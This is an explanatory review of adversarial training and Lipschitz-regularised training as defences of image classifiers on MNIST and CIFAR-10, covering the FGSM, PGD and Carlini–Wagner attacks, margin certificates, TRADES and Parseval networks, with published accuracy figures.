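# Adversarial training versus Lipschitz-regularised training as defences of image classifiers against white-box attacks

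## White-box attacks, Lipschitz constants and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training and Lipschitz-regularised training are two ways to make an image classifier harder to fool. An image classifier here is a neural network that takes a picture's pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Someone who knows the network can usually find a small, barely noticeable change to the pixel values that makes the prediction wrong. Adversarial training attacks the network in this way during training and trains it on the altered pictures. Lipschitz-regularised training limits how fast the scores can change as the picture changes.

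Most experiments that test the two defences use two small datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Researchers normally scale every value to lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10 is much harder to classify. The ordinary networks that Carlini and Wagner (2016) trained for *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, where the best networks of the time reached 95%.

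### Adversarial examples and the white-box attacker

An altered image of this kind is an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found them in deep image classifiers by using optimisation to search for the smallest perturbation that moves an image into a chosen wrong class while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. They found one for every image they tried, on every network. On MNIST, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise about sixteen times as large left the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Random noise is therefore a poor test of robustness, and a useful test has to search for damaging perturbations.

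How well the attacker can search depends on what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attackers in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's full architecture and weights, and can compute the gradient of any score with respect to any pixel. In most of the experiments, the attacker's goal is to make the classifier predict any wrong class. The attacker's capability is limited by a perturbation budget ε, the maximum size of the perturbation δ in a stated norm. The ℓ2 norm ‖δ‖₂ is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value.

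Carlini and Wagner defend the assumption of complete knowledge as realistic, because an attacker who can only query a network can train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original.

### Three attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes a single step:

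x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and J the training loss. The attack changes every pixel by exactly ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. For a linear score w·x, this is the most damaging ℓ∞ perturbation of that size, and it shifts the score by εmn, where n is the number of pixel values and m the average absolute value of a weight. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it produced an error rate of 89.4% on a type of network that normally misclassifies about 1% of test images.

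Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step. In the form used by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, it is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)) )

with a step size α usually well below ε. The operation Π returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget; in the ℓ∞ norm that just means clipping each pixel value to within ε of its original. Recomputing the gradient at each step lets the attack follow a curved loss surface that FGSM treats as flat. The attacker can also restart from random points inside the ball and keep the worst result. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of several images and found final losses tightly clustered, which is their evidence that other attacks relying on gradients alone will not do much better. It is evidence from a handful of images, and they say themselves that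 isolated worse points could exist.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier choose a target class, without a fixed budget. It minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus a constant c times a penalty. The penalty is the amount by which the target class's score trails the highest other score, or zero once the target class leads. If c is too small, the image hardly changes and the attack fails, but too large a c makes the perturbation larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for c by bisection, in 20 rounds of 10,000 optimisation steps each. The attack gives a distance for each image, so an evaluator can calculate the accuracy at any budget by counting the images whose distance exceeds it.

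### The two defences in outline

The 2013 paper contains early forms of both defences. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly renewed pool of adversarial examples into the training data of a small MNIST network. Its test error on clean images fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with ordinary weight decay, but they did not report its robustness. Adversarial training became practical with FGSM, which needs only one gradient step and so is fast enough to repeat for every training image. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and FGSM losses, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Later versions use PGD and minimise the worst loss that the attack can find within the budget. All of these versions train the network against the perturbations that the attack finds, so they give no guarantee against those it misses.

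The same 2013 paper ends its analysis by suggesting a penalty on a bound for each layer's Lipschitz constant. Lipschitz-regularised training developed from this suggestion and has a soft and a hard form. The soft form adds a penalty to the loss to lower the constant, but this penalty competes with the classification loss, so the final constant has no preset limit. In the hard form, the designer builds every layer so that its constant cannot exceed a chosen value, usually 1, whatever the weights. A network of 1-Lipschitz layers is itself 1-Lipschitz, so its outputs never change by more than its input does.

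### Lipschitz constants and the layer-product bound

A function f is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′.

The smallest such L is the global Lipschitz constant. The local constant at an image is the smallest L that holds for inputs near that image, so it can be much smaller. Computing the global constant of a neural network exactly is NP-hard (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026, in *LiST*), so in practice nobody does it for a network of useful size.

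In practice, people compute an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant layer by layer. A linear layer Wx + b stretches differences between inputs by at most the spectral norm of W, its largest singular value. The usual activation function, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, which never increases a difference. If one layer stretches a difference by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch it by at most L₁L₂, so the product of the layer constants is an upper bound for the whole network.

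The bound is valid but often far too high. Szegedy and colleagues listed bounds for the eight layers of AlexNet that range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to about 793,000. The product can be too high because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. For example, one layer might double the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and double the second. Each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the actual constant is 1. A high bound therefore doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, though a low enough bound rules them out.

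### The margin certificate

How small the Lipschitz constant L must be to guarantee robustness depends on the margin M, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Suppose the scores are L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm and the network classifies x correctly, so that M is positive. Then no perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < M/(L√2) can change the prediction. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved this in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

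For any wrong class, δ changes the correct class's score by a and the wrong class's score by b.

1. These are two entries of the vector of score changes, whose length is at most L‖δ‖₂. Hence a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂².
2. The lead of the correct class over the wrong one changes by a − b. Since 2(a² + b²) − (a − b)² = (a + b)², which is never negative, |a − b| ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L‖δ‖₂.
3. If ‖δ‖₂ < M/(L√2), the right-hand side is less than M. The lead was at least M to begin with, so it stays positive.

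The same argument applies to every wrong class, so the correct class keeps the highest score. The worst case is a = −b, where the correct class loses as much as the wrong class gains.

In the ℓ∞ norm the corresponding radius is M/(2L), where L bounds the change in any score per unit of ‖δ‖∞. The correct score can fall by at most L‖δ‖∞ and the rival score can rise by at most the same amount, so the lead shrinks by at most 2L‖δ‖∞. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves the general ℓp version, in which the factor is 2 to the power (p − 1)/p. The L in the ℓ∞ formula differs from the L in the ℓ2 formula, so putting a spectral-norm bound into M/(2L) gives a false certificate.

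Once L is known, the certificate takes one forward pass to compute, but it is weak when L is a loose bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this looseness on MNIST. They compared the radius from the product bound with the radii from estimates of the global and local constants, and with the smallest perturbation that an attack could find. On an ordinary network, each value was larger than the one before it, by factors of 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82, so nearly all of the loss came from multiplying layer constants. This split is approximate because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the attack needed a median perturbation of 0.97.

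They then trained a network by adding √2·cL to every wrong class's score, so that an image counted as correctly classified only if its certified radius exceeded c. The three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02, a distance at which the attack broke more than half of the images on the ordinary network. Raising c much further does not help, because the best solution is then a network that gives every image the same scores.

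### Why a large margin alone proves nothing

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) plots the margin around one CIFAR-10 image for two networks, an ordinary ResNet-56 (a 56-layer convolutional network) and a 1-Lipschitz network. The ResNet-56's margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24.

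By the certificate formula, a margin can fall at a rate of at most L√2. The ResNet-56's margin of 10.2 fell to zero within a distance of 0.07, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103. The 1-Lipschitz network needs a margin of only 0.24 × √2, about 0.34, for its radius. Its margin is thirty times smaller, yet its prediction is safe over more than three times the distance. The comparison covers only one image, but it may understate the difference between the networks, because the ResNet-56's prediction has already failed at 0.07 and might fail sooner in another direction, whereas the 1-Lipschitz network's prediction is proven to hold up to 0.24.

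The margin depends on the scale of the network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 100 also multiplies every margin M and the Lipschitz constant L by 100, but it changes no predictions and, as Chiron and colleagues point out, leaves the certified radius M/(L√2) the same. Training can lower an unconstrained network's loss just by making its scores larger. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes the same objection to standard losses, which raise the margin between scores without necessarily moving the decision boundary further from the image.

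A small Lipschitz constant is not enough on its own, since a network that gives every image the same scores has constant 0 but cannot distinguish between classes. Chiron and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several fixed values of the constant, L. At L = 1, clean accuracy was 63.14%, and certified accuracy, the share of test images correctly classified with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 36/255, was 55.89%. At L = 4 both figures were higher, at 78.17% and 62.12%, because the looser constraint allowed larger margins. At L = 128 clean accuracy rose to 88.55%, but certified accuracy fell to 0.77%.

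### Certified, true and empirical robust accuracy

The true robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can usually compute it, but it has a bound on either side. A valid certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget works, so each correctly classified image with a certificate belongs to the truly robust ones. A successful attack is a counterexample, so every truly robust image survives the attack. Counting images gives

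certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Either bound can be far from the true value. Defensive distillation, an early defence, cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner later attacked the same kind of network and succeeded on 100% of images. An attack can fail because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not lead to them. A loose L is a safer error, since it only makes the certified figure too low, provided L is an upper bound. Brau and colleagues warn that the power method, the standard way of computing spectral norms, approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early can make the certified figure too high.

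The inequality holds only when all three figures use the same norm and budget. The 1-Lipschitz network above has a certified accuracy of 55.89% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, about 0.14, and an empirical robust accuracy of 47.45% at a budget of 0.5 under AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks. The certified figure can exceed the empirical one because the budgets differ. At 0.14, the true robust accuracy lies between 55.89% and the clean accuracy of 63.14%, a fairly tight bracket. The network with L = 128 has a certified accuracy of only 0.77% at 0.14, yet it still classifies 32.76% of images correctly under AutoAttack at more than three times that budget. Its certificates are most likely much too pessimistic, though withstanding these attacks doesn't prove that.

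### Converting between norms

Adversarial training papers mostly report ℓ∞ budgets and Lipschitz papers mostly report ℓ2 ones. For a perturbation of n pixel values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞.

The left side is an equality when δ changes a single value, and the right side is an equality when δ changes every value by the same amount. The factor √n is 28 on MNIST and about 55.4 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Figure as reported | In the other norm |
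|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | permits an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 certificate of 36/255 | guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.65/255 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 | permits an ℓ2 length of up to 8.4 |
| MNIST | ℓ2 certificate of 1.02 | guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.036 |

FGSM moves every pixel by ε, so before any clipping to the 0–1 range its perturbation reaches the upper length in the table, √n·ε. On CIFAR-10, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can therefore move an image about twelve times as far in Euclidean distance as a certificate of 36/255 covers. The MNIST budget of 0.3 is much larger than 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can still read digits with changes of about that size.

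Converting an ℓ∞ guarantee to an ℓ2 guarantee loses just as much. A guarantee against all ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 implies an ℓ2 guarantee of only 8/255, about 0.03, because an ℓ2 attacker may put the whole perturbation into one pixel value. An ℓ2 certificate with a radius above 1 rules out every one-pixel attack, since no pixel value can change by more than 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained a median radius of 1.02 on MNIST, which rules out such attacks on more than half of the test images. The same radius guarantees only 0.036 in the ℓ∞ norm, and they concede that a rival method, using the same network, could certify more than 94% of images at 0.1.

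## Adversarial training with projected gradient descent on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Most later experiments measure a new defence against the form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues proposed in 2017. They wrote its aim as a min–max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For an image x with label y, the inner maximum is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause. Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise the average of these worst-case losses. If that average came close to zero, almost no image would have an adversarial example within the budget. Training on FGSM images fits the same formula, but approximates the inner maximum in one step by treating the loss as linear.

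### The training loop

Mądry and colleagues solve the inner problem with PGD and the outer one with ordinary gradient descent on the weights:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its ℓ∞ budget.
3. Run a fixed number of PGD steps against the current network.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, holding the perturbations fixed.
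5. Update the weights and draw the next batch.

Madry and colleagues train only on attacked images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues used an equal mix of attacked and clean ones. They don't restart PGD within a batch, because each image gets a new random start the next time it comes up. Training takes much more computation than standard training because, with seven PGD steps, each update needs eight forward and backward passes instead of one.

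Step 4 ignores the dependence of the worst perturbation on the weights, which Danskin's theorem justifies. Suppose δ* is the single worst perturbation for the current weights. A small change in the weights alters the loss at δ* and also shifts the worst point. The shift has no first-order effect on the loss, because δ* is already a maximum and no small move within the budget raises the loss appreciably. The gradient of the worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary gradient at the attacked image, so there is no need to differentiate through the PGD steps.

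Neural networks meet the theorem's conditions only roughly. ReLU networks have points where the loss is not differentiable, though training almost never lands exactly on one. If several perturbations are equally bad, a step that lowers the loss at one of them may raise it at another. PGD also finds local maxima, not global ones. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region, so the update still lowers the loss on that adversarial example. In their experiments, the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

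### Why the inner search gives only a lower bound

PGD may not find the worst perturbation within the budget, so training against it minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become worse at finding damaging perturbations, and the training curve looks the same in both cases.

The evidence that PGD searches well enough is experimental. Besides the tightly clustered losses from 100,000 restarts, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss levels off after a few steps. The maxima they reached were distinct, about as far apart as random points in the ball and at angles near 90° to one another. If many separate maxima have nearly the same loss, it matters little which one PGD finds. This argument depends on the gradients being informative.

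### Settings, accuracy and network capacity

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used a small network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.3, and PGD took 40 steps of size 0.01. Ordinary training gave 99.2% accuracy on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM, while PGD training gave 98.8% and 95.6%. The PGD-trained network's accuracy fell to 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

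For CIFAR-10 they used a residual network (a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers) and a version with layers ten times as wide. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and PGD took seven steps of 2/255. They trained each network in three ways and attacked all six trained networks at the same budget.

| Network and training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
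| Simple, ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Simple, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Simple, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

On CIFAR-10, PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy by about eight points. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by less than half a point.

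Mądry and colleagues argue that robust classification needs a larger network because the decision boundary has to separate whole boxes around the images, not just the images. They tested this on MNIST by starting with a tiny network, whose convolutional layers had two and four filters, and repeatedly doubling its size. Under PGD training, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every image, although networks of that size were accurate after ordinary training. The loss on attacked images fell as the networks grew.

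The CIFAR-10 results support the argument less strongly. Widening the PGD-trained network added only 2.1 points of accuracy under the 20-step attack but 7.9 points of clean accuracy, so most of the gain was clean accuracy that the simple network had lost.

### Why one-step training can fail

The two FGSM-trained networks in the table have very high accuracy under FGSM but zero accuracy under PGD. They are the clearest example of training that reduces a lower bound on worst-case error without improving robustness.

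FGSM tests a single point per image, the corner of the ℓ∞ ball given by the signs of the gradient at the clean image. On CIFAR-10 the ball has 2³⁰⁷² corners. The network can therefore lower its training loss without being correct throughout the ball, by bending the loss surface so that the gradient at the clean image leads to a harmless corner. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, attribute this explanation to Tramèr and colleagues: the network can settle into a degenerate solution in which its own gradients produce easy adversarial examples. PGD can follow the bend in the loss surface to a damaging point.

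Both FGSM-trained networks are also more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones (95.1% against 90.3% for the wide network). Mądry and colleagues call this label leaking and attribute it to the very restricted set of perturbations that FGSM produces. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry information about the label that the network can learn to use.

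This failure is usually called catastrophic overfitting, especially when accuracy under PGD collapses abruptly partway through training while accuracy under FGSM keeps rising. It isn't inevitable. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear within the ball, and Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM then finds points close to those PGD finds. Wong and colleagues (2020) made one-step training work on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by starting the step from a random point. Their network had 43.21% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one percentage point below a PGD-trained network from Mądry's group.

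### TRADES

The main variant of PGD training is TRADES, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split the robust error, the share of images that an ideal attacker can get misclassified, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of clean images that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

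A one-dimensional example shows how natural and robust accuracy can conflict. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the correct label alternate between two classes on successive intervals of length ε. The most accurate classifier follows the alternation and has no natural error, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class is wrong on half of the points, but it has no boundary, so its robust error is also 50%.

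TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss:

min over f of E [ CE(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of CE(f(x), f(x′)) ]

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities, and x′ is any image within the budget. The first term rewards accuracy on the clean image. The second penalises disagreement between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images, regardless of the correct label. The inner search is again PGD, but Zhang and colleagues start it from x plus a little Gaussian noise, because the gradient of the disagreement is zero at x.

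The second term of the TRADES loss resembles Lipschitz regularisation because it penalises changes in the output near each training image. However, it penalises only the changes that PGD finds, so it does not bound the Lipschitz constant.

The weight 1/λ sets the balance between the two terms. On CIFAR-10, with an 18-layer residual network, increasing it from 0.1 to 5 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a percentage point over the same range.

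Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network with TRADES at 1/λ = 6 and reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group reached 47.04% under the same attack. Only part of this gain required lower clean accuracy. With 1/λ = 1, TRADES reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under attack, both higher than the Mądry network's results.

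The inner search can also be misleading in TRADES. *AUTO-ART*, a review of robustness testing (Talluri, 2026), cites *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) as finding that TRADES can produce gradient masking at some combinations of batch size, learning rate and weight on the second term. A TRADES network's accuracy under PGD should therefore be checked with other attacks.

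### What stronger attacks did to the published figures

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues invited anyone to attack their adversarially trained networks in *MNIST challenge* (2017) and *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017). They kept the weights secret at first, then released them late in 2017 and ranked white-box attacks by the accuracy the networks retained. The released networks have clean accuracies of 98.53% on MNIST and 87.14% on CIFAR-10, slightly different from those in the paper, so they evidently come from separate training runs.

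Croce and Hein (2020) later tested both networks with AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

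| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
| PGD, one start | 92.52% (100 steps) | 47.04% (20 steps) |
| PGD with restarts | 89.62% (50 restarts) | 45.21% (10 restarts) |
| AutoAttack | 88.50% | 44.04% |
| Best contest entry | 88.00% (August 2021) | 44.71% (August 2018) |

After years of attacks, the measured robust accuracy of the Mądry networks is 4.5 points below the single-start PGD figure on MNIST and 3 points below it on CIFAR-10. By comparison, AutoAttack's figure was more than 10 points below the published one for 13 of the 49 non-randomised models that Croce and Hein re-tested, and more than 30 points below it for eight. The figures for the Mądry networks are still upper bounds, but a large undiscovered weakness seems unlikely after so many different attacks at these budgets.

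TRADES also kept its advantage under AutoAttack. Its CIFAR-10 network retained 53.08% accuracy, nine points more than the Mądry network, compared with a lead of nine to ten points under PGD. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.3, the TRADES network retained about 92.8% accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the gradient attacks were by far the strongest. The better of the two PGD versions reduced the Mądry network's accuracy to 44.28%, compared with 53.10% for Square Attack. On MNIST, Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 88.56%, compared with 90.57% for both PGD versions. Square Attack uses random search, so the MNIST network's gradients must be a poor guide to adversarial examples in places.

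Researchers still use the basic method as a baseline. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) report that a PGD-trained 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 reaches 85.04% clean accuracy, 49.12% under 20-step PGD and 44.28% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is almost the same as the 2017 network's. But the public leaderboard RobustBench now lists adversarially trained networks that reach 67% to 69% and still rank below its top six.

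### How the MNIST network resists ℓ∞ attacks

Mądry and colleagues inspected the MNIST network, which is small enough to examine by eye. Only three of the 32 filters in its first layer have any effect, and each of those has a single non-zero weight. Each of the three therefore acts on one pixel at a time, without combining neighbouring pixels. It computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel value x, which is zero for every pixel darker than the threshold β/α. The first layer therefore passes on three copies of the image, thresholded at different levels.

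Thresholding works well against ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST. If a pixel's original value is below β/α − ε, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε cannot move it from zero in the filtered image. MNIST backgrounds are black, so when ε = 0.3, any threshold β/α above 0.3 protects the whole background. CIFAR-10 photographs contain many intermediate pixel values, which thresholding cannot protect in this way. This is probably one reason the same method gives 88% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10.

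The network learned the thresholds during training. The second layer's weights are also sparse, and the output layer has strongly uneven class biases, perhaps because some digits are easier to attack and the network has become less likely to predict them. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

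The thresholds probably also explain the weak gradients. A ReLU filter has zero gradient below its threshold, so a gradient attack has no information about what would happen if a background pixel became bright enough to cross it.

### Attacks in other norms

A network that relies on each pixel changing only slightly should be weak against large changes to a few pixels. In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested this on the trained network that Mądry's group had published. They measured perturbations in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms and in ℓ0, the number of pixels changed. They ran many attacks in each norm, including several that need no gradients, and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. For comparison, they also attacked an ordinary convolutional network and another whose input they binarised by setting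 each pixel to black or white at a cut-off of 0.5.

Each cell gives the accuracy at the stated budget, followed by the median size of the smallest successful perturbation.

| Network | ℓ∞, budget 0.3 | ℓ2, budget 1.5 | ℓ0, budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0%, 0.08 | 8%, 1.1 | 19%, 9 pixels |
| Binarised input | 64%, 0.34 | 3%, 0.9 | 38%, 11 pixels |
| Mądry | 88%, 0.34 | 35%, 1.4 | 0%, 4 pixels |

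In the ℓ0 norm, the adversarially trained network was less robust than the undefended one. For half of the images, changing four pixels or fewer was enough to fool it, against nine for the undefended network. In the ℓ2 norm, adversarial training helped a little. Schott and colleagues describe the ℓ2 perturbations as no larger than for undefended networks. That is somewhat too harsh given accuracies of 35% against 8%, but the median distance rose only from 1.1 to 1.4, a small gain compared with the one in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 perturbation of length 1.4 can change seven pixels by 0.5 each, well beyond the 0.3 per pixel used in training.

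Nothing in the training objective required more. Even perfect robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 would imply an ℓ2 radius of only 0.3.

The ℓ∞ result depends closely on the training budget. Accuracy falls from 88% at a perturbation size of 0.3 to 50% at 0.34. Mądry and colleagues' plots also show a sharp drop just beyond 0.3, as one would expect if background pixels begin to cross a threshold there. No MNIST defence could work against much larger perturbations, because an attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey.

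Binarising the input gave the same median ℓ∞ distance as adversarial training. Schott and colleagues conclude that the Mądry network is not much better than this simple trick, though its accuracy is 24 points higher at an ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3. The binarised network's 64% accuracy may also overstate its robustness, because binarisation removes the gradients entirely and attackers have to approximate them.

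The ℓ2 figures depended heavily on the choice of attack. Mądry and colleagues had used PGD to report good ℓ2 robustness, with a median distance above 5, and Schott and colleagues' ℓ2 version of PGD left the network with 88% accuracy at a budget of 1.5. The Boundary Attack cut this to 37%. It uses only the predicted class, starting from a heavily perturbed image that the network already misclassifies and moving it towards the original for as long as the prediction stays wrong. With gradient attacks designed for the ℓ2 norm, Rony and colleagues measured 67.3% at the same budget for an MNIST network trained by Mądry's method, almost twice the 35% that Schott and colleagues found with all their attacks together. Comparisons with Lipschitz-regularised networks mostly use ℓ2 budgets, so the choice of attack matters there too. Qian and Wegman, for example, tested both Mądry models with the Carlini–Wagner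 attack, which relies on gradients.

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network's robustness transferred better to ℓ2 attacks. Rony and colleagues found 56.1% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ2 radius that an ℓ∞ guarantee of 8/255 would imply. A network they trained on their own ℓ2 attack reached 67.6%, so training with the same norm as the test still added more than 11 points.

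Schott and colleagues also built a classifier with the opposite strengths. It fits a separate generative model to each digit and predicts the digit whose model best accounts for the image. It kept 80% accuracy at the ℓ2 budget of 1.5 and 78% with 12 pixels changed, but only 8% at the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The 80% and 78% figures may be too high because the classifier's structure prevents attackers from computing ordinary gradients, although the team designed an attack specifically for it.

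## Parseval networks compared with fast-gradient adversarial training

Szegedy and colleagues calculated layer-by-layer bounds for AlexNet in 2013, which led them to suggest penalising such bounds during training. They proposed the penalty mainly to improve accuracy on new images, and did not test it. For a convolutional layer, they used the Fourier transform to split the convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency. The layer's spectral norm is the largest singular value of any of these matrices.

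*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) presents a training method based on limiting a network's Lipschitz constant. If the network's scores are Λ-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm, any attack with an ℓ2 budget of ε can raise the average cross-entropy loss by at most √2·Λ·ε, because the loss changes by at most √2 times the change in the scores. The method tries to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at or below 1, so that the product of the layer constants doesn't grow with depth.

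### The orthogonality penalty

A linear layer has constant 1 if all the singular values of its weight matrix W equal 1. A square matrix with this property is orthogonal. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, the rows must have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another. Such a matrix is called a Parseval tight frame, which gives the networks their name. The penalty for each layer is

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

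where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In terms of the singular values σᵢ, the penalty is (β/2) Σ(σᵢ² − 1)², plus a constant if W has more columns than rows. It therefore pushes large singular values down and small ones up.

One gradient step on this penalty can be the same as one step of Björck orthogonalisation, an iterative algorithm that finds the orthogonal matrix nearest to a given one:

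1. The gradient of R is 2βW(WᵀW − I).
2. A step of size α changes W to W + 2αβ·W(I − WᵀW).
3. The first-order Björck step changes W to W + ½·W(I − WᵀW).

The gradient step and the Björck step agree when 2αβ = ½, as they do for the values Brau and colleagues use, α = β = ½. Cisse and colleagues left out the factor of 2 in the gradient, so their update is W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, which matches the Björck step when β = ½ (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*).

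Parseval training applies this update once after each ordinary gradient step. For large fully connected layers it updates only a random subset of rows, 30% in the experiments, to save computation.

### Why the layers are only close to orthogonal

The Parseval update changes each singular value σ of a weight matrix to σ + βσ(1 − σ²). With β = ½, a singular value of 1.2 becomes 0.936 after one step and 0.994 after two. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 for their convolutional CIFAR networks, which moves 1.2 only to 1.1998 in one step. When a singular value is near 1, each update at this β removes about 0.06% of its remaining distance from 1, so halving that distance takes about 1,150 updates, or three passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Meanwhile, every gradient step on the classification loss can push the weights away from orthogonality.

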